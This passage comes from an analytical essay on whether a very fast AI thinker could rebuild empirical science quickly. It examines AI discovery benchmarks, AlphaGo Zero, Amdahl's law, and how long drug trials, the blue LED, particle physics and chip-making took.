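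In another test, Albert had to find a good alloy by adjusting 40 quantities and was penalized for each experiment after the first 15. Letting it write its own programs did not reliably help. When programs were allowed, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. This difference hardly matters when a simulator returns results immediately. If each experiment took a week and they had to run one at a time, 35 would take eight months and 159 would take three years.

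Models have shown similar weaknesses on related benchmarks. NewtonBench (2025) tests whether they can discover altered versions of known physical laws by experimenting. They succeeded less often as the systems became more complicated, and even slight noise in the measurements hurt their performance a lot. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes another 2025 benchmark, by Sun and Saparov, in which models must find the simplest hypothesis that explains some observations in an invented world. Models did reasonably well in simple worlds but much worse in complex ones.

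The models in ARIA's worlds did not know the laws of those worlds, but they still had almost all their other knowledge. Their training had included thousands of accounts of how to control an experiment, and they received descriptions of their instruments in ordinary language. An agent that could not read human books would have to develop its own methods of investigation, or already have them from whatever experience made it intelligent.

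### Finding laws in raw data

Programs that find laws in numbers are much older than language models. BACON, described by Pat Langley in 1981, could rediscover Kepler's third law from a table of each planet's distance from the sun, D, and the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. It tried products and ratios of the columns until it found one that was the same for every planet. If D and P are both set to 1 for the Earth, then D³/P² is 1. For Jupiter, D is 5.20 and P is 11.86, so D³ and P² are both about 141 and the ratio is again 1.

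BACON needed very little data and no textbook, but a person had already chosen distance and period as the quantities to measure. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) surveys fourteen automated discovery systems, from BACON to recent AI scientists, and finds that they work within a language of quantities or operations that their designers fixed in advance. Most only search for answers in that language. A few can add to it, for instance by naming a useful combination of existing parts, but none of the fourteen takes a theory that already fits the data and finds an equally accurate one with less structure.

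AI-Newton, built by a team at Peking University in 2025, goes further than BACON because it defines many of its own concepts. The team gave it noisy data on positions and times from 46 simulated mechanics experiments with objects such as balls and springs, but no definitions of mass, force or energy. It looked for simple relationships in one experiment at a time, defined useful quantities as concepts, and tried to extend its laws to other experiments. It typically found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

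AI-Newton is the closest anyone has come to the task Jilk sets his agent, and it succeeded without any physics text. But the researchers chose the experiments, divided each scene into separate objects and supplied the mathematical operations. A camera pointed at a room provides none of this. In the terms used for titotal's falling apple, the researchers gave AI-Newton most of the bridge rules that connect laws to observations, and it had to find only the laws.

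Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues obtained a very different result in 2025 with a neural network trained on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict very accurately where planets would go. The researchers then trained it a little further to report the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described its answers. If it had learned Newton's law, the formula would have been Gm₁m₂/r² for every solar system. Instead, the formula was wrong, and it was different for each solar system.

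The network had apparently learned shortcuts for continuing an orbit, which work without any concept of gravity. Its training rewarded only accurate prediction and did not favor a single law that covered every case. AI-Newton succeeded on comparable data because its designers built it to search for short formulas that carry over between experiments. Mullainathan similarly thinks researchers should judge AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as by how accurately they predict. A superintelligence that set out to understand the world could apply those standards itself, so the orbit study is better evidence about one way of training than about machines in general.

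An agent that invents its own concepts also needs to recognise when they are useless. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests the common requirement that a simplified description of a system should predict its own future values. A description that represents every state of the weather as zero meets this requirement, since it always correctly predicts another zero. On 129 simulated chaotic systems, a description like this passed 124 times and failed the other five only because of numerical errors.

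A second requirement, that the description preserve certain measurable quantities, ruled out the empty description every time, but people had to choose those quantities beforehand. The study's own method for proposing simplified descriptions did not produce one that met both requirements for any of the 129 systems. The method was simple and used only linear combinations of the variables, so a better one might succeed.

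### Whether two artificial scientists agree

If separate learners build the same theory from the same data, an agent that starts alone might end up with physics that people recognise. Xinghong Fu, Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark tested this in 2025 by training many neural networks on standard problems in mechanics, changing only the random numbers they started from. The networks arrived at different theories when they learned from few kinds of physical system. They tended to agree more as the researchers added systems, though some still formed separate groups.

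As the systems became more complicated, the networks moved from a theory resembling Hamiltonian mechanics towards one resembling Lagrangian mechanics. Hamiltonian mechanics describes motion with positions and momenta, while Lagrangian mechanics uses positions and velocities. The two make the same predictions for ordinary mechanical systems, and physicists routinely translate between them. Two sciences could therefore use different basic quantities without being incommensurable.

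The experiment gives the natural abstraction hypothesis only limited support, because the researchers designed the networks to calculate motion from the rates of change of a single function, a form that both human formulations share. A learner without that design would have many more theories to choose from, and nobody has shown that it would settle on one of ours.

### Learning Go without human games

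Machines have rebuilt a body of human knowledge most completely in the board game Go. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play without using any records of human games. It started with the rules and random moves, then played against itself and used the results to improve its choice of moves and its estimate of who was winning. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero, introduced later that year, extended the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

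AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human Go players had developed over centuries, and later played some variations of its own instead. Human beginners learn early about ladders, long chains of moves in which one player chases the other's stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them surprisingly late. What it learned overlapped heavily with human knowledge, although it learned some of it in a different order.

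People have played Go for at least 2,500 years, so AlphaGo Zero's three days of training represent an acceleration of about 300,000 times. By Jilk's estimate of how long people took to develop science, his agent would need to work only 1,000 times faster than humanity to rebuild it in a century. But AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator, because the rules of Go determine exactly what follows from each move. Played one after another at an hour each, its games would have taken about 560 years. An agent that does not know the laws of physics cannot simulate the world accurately enough to discover them this way, so it has to get at least some of its results from observations or experiments in the real world.

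### Can a language model invent an axiom?

Games and mathematics also have the advantage of fixed rules. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who has worked on AI systems for both, points out that Einstein, by contrast, had to change the rules. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models cannot do this. It distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. *Deduction* works out what follows from a rule. *Induction* infers a rule from many cases. *Abduction* proposes an explanation for a surprising result, which may require a rule nobody has thought of.

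Zahavy thinks AI has largely mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction. He thinks a current model could plausibly have derived general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein was working with by 1915. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the correct equations but rejected them because they mistakenly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to recover. A machine that systematically tested which assumptions to drop might have caught the error sooner.

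But Zahavy doubts that a model could have come up with the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. Newton's theory matched almost every measurement, so a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. It might have explained Mercury's orbit by adding an unseen planet, as astronomers did when they proposed Vulcan. In Zahavy's account, Einstein reached his idea by imagining what a falling person would feel. Language models process words about falling but have no experience of it. He proposes giving AI systems *world models*, simulated environments where they can act and see what happens, so that they can perform thought experiments.

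If Zahavy is right, Jilk's agent might be better placed than a language model, because it would learn directly from the world, without text. Zahavy's argument is about systems that have only text.

Zahavy's historical case is also less clear than it seems. Adding a planet is a reasonable response to a strange orbit, since Le Verrier had predicted Neptune that way in 1846. Einstein also had a serious problem to solve, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI searching the literature for contradictions might have noticed this conflict. Such a system can find a reason to change theories even when their prediction errors are tiny.

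The replies mostly question whether a thinker needs a body. Balani and Panda recount that Zheng-Xin pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations in another way, largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum theory and treating gravity as the effect of a massless particle. Although Feynman already knew the equations he was trying to derive and used quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1911, his derivation shows that a thinker can reach the same physics from different starting concepts, as an agent with alien concepts would need to do.

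In another reply, Farmer argues that some abduction is a matter of recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. One example might be the mass that makes an object hard to push and the mass that gravity pulls on. A good diagram or notation could reveal the match without any physical sensation.

Balani and Panda use the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. In their account, classical physics predicted that a hot object would give off infinite energy, and Planck changed an assumption to avoid this absurdity, without needing to imagine any sensations. They conclude that language models lack a physical mechanism that penalizes errors heavily enough to force a change of theory, and that this mechanism is more basic than a body. As evidence, they cite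 a result in which a model's accuracy fell from 100 to 17 percent as problems became harder, while the spread of probabilities over its possible outputs hardly changed.

In October 1900 Planck was responding mainly to new measurements of infrared radiation, which disagreed with the formula he had been defending. He found one that fitted the data, and two months later he introduced fixed amounts of energy to justify it. The prediction of infinite energy became important only afterwards. So the discovery began with fitting a curve, which machines do well, and the new axiom came from trying to explain why the curve worked.

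It is also unclear why the consequences of an error have to be physical. Albert's language models did not change during a run, but the system around them compared hypotheses with experimental results, and Albert still found all five rules of an unfamiliar chemistry. While ARIA keeps those rules secret, outsiders cannot judge whether any of them required a new concept. ARIA's web version, *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), mentions the common criticism that models cannot invent categories that go against accepted ideas. The researchers are not sure the criticism is correct and ask for experiments that could settle the question.

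Recent mathematics also makes it harder to argue that AI cannot come up with new ideas. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. According to 张, Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature. The result shows that a system can create useful concepts that nobody gave it, at least where it can check its own reasoning. It does not refute Zahavy, because he limits his proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences.

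### The combination nobody has tested

None of the systems in these studies was a superintelligence. The most capable were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and those trained on none were small programs or networks built for a narrow task. A much stronger system might succeed with the same information where a weak one, such as Hla's, failed. Strong systems that succeed, as GPT-5.5 did in chemistry, may be relying on human methods that Jilk's agent would lack.

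A closer test would train a very capable learner only on unlabelled instrument readings. The learner would control the instruments but receive no list of objects or useful quantities, and researchers would count the experiments it needed to reach, say, Newton's laws or the periodic table. They would then have to estimate how long those experiments would take outside a simulator. Albert's instruments were software, AI-Newton's springs were simulated and AlphaGo Zero played its games inside a computer, so none of these systems had to wait for metal to cool or a crystal to grow.

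## How long empirical science takes, and where the time goes

A doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents strokes has to give it to people and wait to see who has one, and thinking faster would not shorten the wait. Jilk's third premise, that observation and experiment cannot run at the speed of computation, is clearly true of research like this. But his conclusion also requires the delays to add up to decades or centuries. Many discoveries did take that long, though often for reasons that would not have delayed a faster thinker.

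### Four uses of time

Research time goes to thinking, making instruments and materials, waiting on nature, and waiting on people and institutions. Waiting on nature means waiting for processes that happen at their own pace, such as growth, radioactive decay, the motion of a planet or the course of a disease. Waiting on people includes applying for money, getting permission and recruiting volunteers.

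All four include some serial time. A metallurgist with 500 furnaces can test 500 alloys as quickly as one, but she has to build the furnaces first.

Computer engineers have a formula, called Amdahl's law, for the effect of speeding up only one part of a job. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and becomes s times faster while everything else stays the same, the project takes

(1 − f) + f/s

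of its original time. The biologist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives the example of a project in which reading and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of the time. Doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. If thinking took half the time, even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the total. For a project to finish 1,000 times sooner, thinking would have to make up at least 99.9 percent of it.

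### Orbits, particles and waves

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe measured the positions of the planets from about 1576 until his death in 1601. Johannes Kepler, who had joined him in 1600, used the measurements to work out by 1605 that Mars moves in an ellipse. A dispute with Brahe's heirs over the data delayed publication until 1609. In 1687, Isaac Newton published the law of gravity that explains the ellipse.

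Brahe's observations took about 25 of these 111 years. A much faster thinker with his notebooks could have skipped most of the rest, although Newton also used later measurements, including a better figure for the size of the Earth.

Observations can sometimes be shortened too, by watching something that moves faster. Mars takes 687 days to orbit the sun, and Kepler compared sightings 687 days apart, when Mars was back in the same place but the Earth was not. Jupiter's moon Io completes an orbit in 1.8 days and Callisto in 16.7. Callisto's orbit is 4.46 times as wide as Io's and takes 9.43 times as long, and 4.46³ and 9.43² are both about 89. A few weeks with a telescope are therefore enough to find Kepler's third law, which BACON recovered from planetary data. Galileo discovered these moons in 1610, soon after the telescope was invented. Brahe's observations took so long partly because he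 worked before then and couldn't watch these faster orbits.

Physicists took 48 years to discover the Higgs boson. Peter Higgs and other theorists published the idea behind it in 1964. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, began planning the necessary machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1984. CERN's member states approved it in 1994, and engineers finished it in 2008. Nine days after the first beams circulated, an electrical fault damaged dozens of magnets and stopped the machine for 14 months. High-energy collisions began in March 2010, and CERN physicists announced the discovery in July 2012.

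A faster thinker could have shortened the two decades before planning began, and perhaps avoided the fault. It would still have needed to manufacture 1,232 main magnets, each 15 metres long, and then spend time collecting data, because only about one collision in several billion produces a Higgs boson. With the industry of the 1990s, that would probably have taken a decade or more. Politics also played a part, as Congress cancelled a more powerful American collider in 1993, after construction had started.

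Gravitational waves took even longer. Einstein predicted these ripples in space in 1916, and detectors in the United States first registered one in September 2015. For about 40 years the main obstacle was a theoretical debate that a faster thinker could have skipped. Einstein argued in 1936 that the waves did not exist, before finding a mistake in his argument, and in the 1950s physicists were still debating whether the waves carried energy.

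A superintelligence would still have needed the LIGO detectors to observe a gravitational wave. The first wave they detected changed the length of their four-kilometre arms by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly 1/400 of the width of a proton. Measuring this required lasers, which date from 1960, along with excellent mirrors and a large vacuum system. Construction began in 1994, and the original detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 without finding anything. After an upgrade, they detected a wave before their first official observing run had started. Nearly all the time after 1960 was spent building and getting approval to build.

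An agent that only wanted to know whether gravitational waves existed could have found out sooner. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pair of dense stars orbiting each other. By the end of 1978, four years of timing the pulses from one star with a large radio telescope had shown that the orbit was shrinking at the rate Einstein's theory predicts if gravitational waves carry energy away.

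The searches for the Higgs boson and gravitational waves are also poor guides to how long useful science takes. Physicists needed huge machines to test these theories because the effects are rare or tiny. Engineers have built computers, rockets and nuclear reactors without either result.

### Ten years for a drug

Drug development is the best-measured case, and much of its waiting is hard to avoid. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives these averages for successful drugs in 2011–2020:

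| Stage | Purpose | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Check safety in a small group | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | Look for a benefit and choose a dose | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | Compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment in a large group | 3.3 years |
| Review | Regulators examine the results | 1.3 years |

These add up to 10.5 years. *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), from IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, gives a median of ten years for clinical development in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so clinical development has recently become slower.

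Discovery and laboratory work come before any of this. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* followed nine companies from their first financing. Human trials began a median of 5.1 years later, and approval came after a median of 13.5 years.

IQVIA Institute's *Global Trends in R&D 2024* (2024) calculated that 45 percent of drug development time falls between the end of one trial and the start of the next phase. The share ranged from 13 percent for rare cancers to 59 percent for infectious and heart diseases. IQVIA Institute's later *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* used a different method and found gaps of only 17 months per programme, down from 32 months in 2022. The 17 months are about 16 percent of the 2024 median development time. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026)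 found that the gaps then grew by three months in 2025.

Recruiting patients is also slow. It took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. A faster thinker could prepare the next trial during the current one, but it would still have to find people with the disease who were willing to take part.

Institutions can speed up when they try. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the agency's median review time fell from 26.6 months before October 1992 to 9.9 months in 2012–2022. pharmaphorum's *Clinical trial setup times fall sharply in UK* (2026) reports that setup times fell 35 percent after regulatory reform.

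COVID-19 vaccines showed how much the process could be shortened. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on their vaccine's design in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published. The first volunteer received a dose in March, the large trial began in July, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. The design drew on years of earlier research, but testing and manufacturing took almost all of the eleven months from January to December. Researchers had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the virus to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Doubling the number of volunteers would have roughly halved that wait but not shortened the four weeks between the two doses.

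Early results from AI-enabled drug programmes also suggest that better design does not make each trial faster. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that 75 percent of these programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than at comparable companies. The number of programmes was small, and their Phase II success rate was about average. Roland found no effect on overall speed. Fewer failures mean fewer attempts for each useful drug, but a successful attempt still takes about ten years.

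### Twenty-four years for a blue light

Materials research can take decades even when individual experiments take only hours. In 1969, researchers at the American company RCA grew a crystalline film of gallium nitride, a promising material for blue light-emitting diodes. The Japanese company Nichia did not announce a bright blue diode until 1993.

The first obstacle was crystal quality. RCA cancelled its project in 1974, but Isamu Akasaki continued in Japan. His student Hiroshi Amano made more than 1,500 attempts over about two years before growing a good crystal in the mid-1980s. With more reactors, he could have made many of those attempts at the same time.

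A diode also needs a layer in which missing electrons carry the current. Adding magnesium should have produced one, but for years the crystals barely conducted. In 1989 Akasaki and Amano found that an electron beam made them conduct. Three years later, Shuji Nakamura's group at Nichia explained that hydrogen from the growing process had been blocking the magnesium, and that heating the crystal in nitrogen drove it out.

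The heating takes less than an hour. Anyone with a magnesium-doped crystal and a furnace could have tried it in the 1970s, so this step came late because nobody knew which experiment to do. A much faster thinker might have suspected hydrogen early and saved more than a decade. It would still have needed a reactor and many attempts to grow good crystals, but with several reactors the whole project might have taken a few years.

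### From bare ground to a computer chip

Jilk's agent has to make thousands of such discoveries, and many of them depend on earlier ones. Jilk lists only a few milestones between learning how objects move and making transistors. A fuller version of the chain, starting with no human equipment, looks like this:

| Stage | What it requires first | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Senses and a way to handle objects | The agent compares lengths, weights, times and temperatures |
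| Tools and furnaces | Basic measurement, stone, clay and fuel | It cuts, grinds and heats materials in a controlled way |
| Metals | Furnaces and ores | It smelts copper and iron, and draws wire |
| Electric power | Wire, iron and accurate machine parts | It builds generators |
| Raw silicon | Electric furnaces, quartz and carbon | Heating to about 2,000°C gives silicon about 98 percent pure |
| Pure silicon | Raw silicon, acids, hydrogen and distillation equipment | Purification leaves less than one foreign atom per billion, and a batch takes days |
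| Single crystals | Pure silicon and precise temperature control | A crystal grows from the melt at about a millimetre a minute |
| Chips | Crystals, lenses, vacuum pumps, light-sensitive chemicals and very clean air | Hundreds of steps print and etch the circuits over about three months |

The agent could do some of this work in parallel, such as developing lenses and acids while it was still improving its metals. But it couldn't draw copper wire before it had copper, or purify silicon before it had made any.

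An agent that already had the factories and the recipes could go from quartz to chip in a few months. Growing a two-metre silicon crystal takes about 33 hours. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius isolated silicon in 1824, and engineers made the first silicon chips around 1960. People spent almost all of the time in between discovering what to do, building the equipment to do it, and working on other things because they had no reason to want a chip.

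A simple formula shows what the agent's total would depend on. Let d be the number of steps in the longest sequence in which each depends on the one before, r the rounds of trial and error per step, and t the time per round. The sequence takes

d × r × t.

If rebuilding science took 200 steps, with ten rounds of experiments per step and a week per round, it would take 2,000 weeks, or 38 years. If the agent tried many variants at once and needed only two rounds per step, it would take less than eight years. If it needed ten rounds per step and each took four months because it had to build new equipment every time, it would take 667 years. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Jilk's "decades or centuries" is within this range, but so is a much shorter delay.

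### Borrowed equipment

An agent running on a computer would start with hardware and a power supply that people had already provided, and perhaps with robots or a laboratory. If it had no way to move objects, it would need people's help to begin the chain.

The Antikythera mechanism supports Jilk's point that tools are hard to understand without their makers' explanations. Divers recovered this ancient Greek device from a shipwreck in 1901. Scholars shared many concepts with its makers and could read some of its inscriptions, but they still took most of a century to work out how its gears predicted the positions of the sun and moon.

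But the mechanism was a single corroded object that nobody could operate. Most laboratory equipment still works, so an agent could press the buttons and see what happened. It could notice that turning an oven's dial makes the inside hotter without knowing that people use the oven to dry glassware. It could learn what a balance, a microscope or a power supply does in a similar way.

In a well-stocked laboratory, the agent could skip most of the steps leading to pure silicon, because people would already have mined, refined and purified the materials. It couldn't read the labels on the bottles, but it could measure each substance's density, its melting point and the light it absorbed. If the agent worked out that its thinking depended on its processor, it would also have a finished example of what it was trying to make.

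Learning to run a modern chip factory by experimenting would be much harder. Its machines have thousands of settings, and a wrong one can ruin the product or damage the machine. But the factory's computers store temperatures, gas flows and timings as numbers, along with measurements of the resulting chips. A system that could match these numbers to what the machines did might recover the recipes without understanding the manuals. It would still need people to repair the machines and deliver chemicals.

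### How much of research is thinking?

In 2017 someone asked Rob Bensinger of MIRI how much of science is cognitive work and how much is running experiments, and whether anyone had tried to measure this. Bensinger cited no measurement, but replied that MIRI judges strategies for ending the period of danger from AI partly by how much physical experimentation they need, how fast the experiments can run, how many can run at once, and how hard the equipment is to build and operate. Because he expected AI to have large advantages in speed, he called the time experiments take an important limiting factor. So even people at MIRI, the organisation best known for expecting a fast takeover, accepted a version of Jilk's third premise.

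Several surveys cover how scientists spend their working hours, but none measures how long thinking delays a discovery. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), 4,175 American professors reported spending an average of 39 percent of their time on research and 9 percent on raising money. The Scientist's *A Week in a Scientist's Life*, an older survey of 347 readers, found that experiments, writing and reading together took up more than half of their time.

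Pearson Lab's *Time allocation in neuroscience research* (2016) surveyed about 95 neuroscientists, who reported spending a median of 26 percent of their research time analysing data and 24 percent collecting it. In *Days in the Life of a Postdoc*, two biologists recorded their working days for several weeks. One spent 25 percent of the time on laboratory work and 8 percent on data analysis, and the other spent 32 percent on each.

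If laboratory work takes 24 to 32 percent of research time, making everything else instant would make research three to four times faster. That is far short of 1,000 times, but hours of work are a poor measure of delay. A biologist may spend ten minutes setting up a cell culture, then write a grant application for two days while it grows. Her diary would show mostly writing, even though she was waiting for the cells to get her result. Conversely, a year of confusion about what to try next may appear in a diary as a year of laboratory work.

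Lists of tasks have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* judged that only six of the 14 tasks medical scientists perform require abstract reasoning alone, and that only one of those six is among the five most important. The tasks that require more than that include preparing tissue samples and using microscopes, but also directing studies, which is partly thinking. The count doesn't show how long each task takes.

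Robots could do some of the physical work. The University of Manchester's *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?* describes research in automated bioscience laboratories, where people still had to check data and prepare, repair and supervise the robots. Automation increased some of this work and created new kinds. A superintelligence with good robots, however, might not need people for these tasks.

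Work by economists also implies that faster thinking could speed up science more than Amdahl's law allows. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They warn that a bottleneck at any stage, such as clinical trials, can hold back the whole process. But their model multiplies the productivity of the four stages together, so if the first three each became ten times as productive and testing did not improve, science as a whole would become 1,000 times as productive. Under Amdahl's law, if testing took a quarter of the time, research would become only four times faster even if the other stages took no time.

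The two calculations differ because Amdahl's law assumes that researchers run the same tests as before, while the economists' model lets better questions and designs make each test more valuable. The blue diode fits the economists' model better, since one good idea about hydrogen could have replaced years of experiments. A vaccine trial fits Amdahl's law, because people still have to take both doses and be exposed to the virus. In Pearson Lab's survey, neuroscientists who spent a larger share of their time designing experiments tended to spend a smaller share collecting and analysing data. This is a small hint that planning can save work, though the lab cautions that the pattern may be spurious.

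## How far can thinking replace or shorten experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for results. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts travel to 0.2 hours, but the whole trip still takes 1.2 hours, which is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop.

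Amdahl's law works for any number of parts. If the parts of a job take T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and become s₁, s₂, s₃ times faster, the whole job takes

T₁/s₁ + T₂/s₂ + T₃/s₃ + …

Suppose a research project takes people ten years, with four years of thinking, three of building equipment and three of waiting on nature:

| | Thinking | Building | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At human speed | 4 years | 3 years | 3 years | 10 years |
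| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 1.5 days | 3 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| Building also 10 times faster, waiting 3 times | 1.5 days | 0.3 years | 1 year | 1.3 years |

All these inputs are assumptions. But for any similar project, thinking a million times faster instead of a thousand would save only another day and a half. Any large further gain has to come from spending less time building and waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect better thinking to shorten that time too, because a fast thinker would notice that experiments were slowing it down and look for ways around them.

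Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, applied similar arithmetic to a three-year biomedical project. They assumed 24 months of thinking and writing, nine months of laboratory work and three months of waiting for biological processes that nothing could speed up. They supposed that future AI could make the thinking and writing 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, based on the largest speed-ups reported for individual tasks. The project would then take 3.6 months, and waiting would make up 83 percent of it instead of 8 percent.

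Nearly all of the eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted thought these factors were too high for forming hypotheses and for designing and running experiments. However, the calculation assumes that researchers keep their current methods, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares propose changing them.

### Answers in old data

They first suggest thinking harder about existing observations. The best-known success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds up, and finding its shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million shapes. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, doing the same in a laboratory would in some sense have taken millions of researcher-years.

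But AlphaFold could save an enormous number of experiments because laboratories had already done many. It learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that they had measured since the late 1950s. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes its strength to this specialised data. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, and its accuracy drops when few relatives are known.

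AI can also use what it has learned to propose better candidates for testing. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes laboratory tests of proteins that two Claude models designed to attach to 15 targets. More than 20 percent of the designs worked, but the rate ranged from 90 percent on some targets to zero on others. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40 percent of Claude's designs worked on one target, compared with 3.7 percent of people's designs in an earlier competition. At those rates, a laboratory would have to test an average of 2.5 of Claude's designs, or 27 of the human ones, to find one that worked. The time saved is proportionally smaller, because a laboratory can test 27 designs at once.

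In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* puts the database at 1.94 billion groups of similar protein sequences. The agents narrowed about 3,500 candidates down to 20. One agent read the DNA next to an unusual enzyme's gene as plain letters and noticed a short pattern repeating at regular intervals. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes.

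Old data also helped answer whether the viruses use the repeats. An earlier study of one virus showed that the repeats are very active during an infection. Within 15 minutes, short RNA molecules copied from them made up as much as 8 percent of all the RNA copied from the virus's DNA. But new laboratory experiments are needed to find out what the system does and whether the enzyme works at all, since nobody yet knows the first and the team had not shown the second.

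Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding" and that he had shared drafts with Claude. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thinks it more likely that earlier knowledge and human direction guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the company said in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. If Mestre is right, the 21 hours leave out some of the thinking behind the discovery.

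### Faster, cheaper and richer tests

A quick test can sometimes replace a slow one. In the 1990s, researchers began to judge HIV drugs by the amount of virus in patients' blood, which changes within weeks, instead of waiting to see who fell ill or died.

Heart medicine shows how reasoning without a trial can go wrong. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that a patient may die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. A trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo. A superintelligence might have suspected the danger, but it would have needed either a very good model of the heart or data on who died to confirm it.

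Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest running many unreliable tests at once. If a test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98 percent of the time. This works only if the tests go wrong independently. Testing a drug on 25 groups of mice will not reveal a side effect that occurs only in people.

Parallel testing has already greatly shortened some searches. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a team that tested 30 catalysts in two hours in search of one that would help turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. A learning program chose what to try, and chemists could inspect and edit its reasoning. The team found a record-breaking catalyst in five weeks and estimated that conventional methods would have taken 60 weeks. But if each round of tests depends on the results of the last, adding test stations does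 not remove the need for another round.

Another approach is to collect complicated data quickly and spend more effort on interpreting it. In shotgun sequencing, for example, geneticists break many copies of a long piece of DNA into random fragments, read them, and have a computer work out their order from the overlaps. This avoids a lot of slow work mapping where each fragment belongs. It fails when a repetitive stretch of DNA is longer than the fragments, because they then fit together in several ways. Partly for this reason, about 8 percent of the human genome was missing from the standard sequence until 2022, when geneticists filled the gaps using machines that read much longer fragments.

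Space probes also have to get as much as possible from each experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers plan probes very carefully and include instruments that can run new experiments after launch. NASA's two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, carried several instruments to look for life. One experiment gave the result expected from living microbes, but another instrument, which heated soil samples, found no clear sign of organic matter. In 2008 a later lander discovered that Martian soil contains perchlorate, a chemical that can destroy organic matter when heated. Viking's designers had not known to allow for perchlorate, and they could not change the instrument once it was on Mars.

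### Better equipment and designs that allow for doubt

The Human Genome Project is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of people working on their own bottlenecks. Its planners expected to need 15 years and $3 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares say it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and that improved methods and equipment did most of the work in the final two years. The fastest progress came a little earlier. Between early 1999 and June 2000, new automated machines helped the project go from a small part of the sequence to a draft covering about 90 percent. A faster thinker might have designed those machines sooner, but it would still have needed to get hundreds of them built.

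AI can already design some equipment better than people can. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes programs that found arrangements for quantum experiments that human physicists had been unable to find. Laboratories have since carried out many of these experiments. The programs have also designed very sensitive gravitational-wave detectors, but such a detector would still take years to build.

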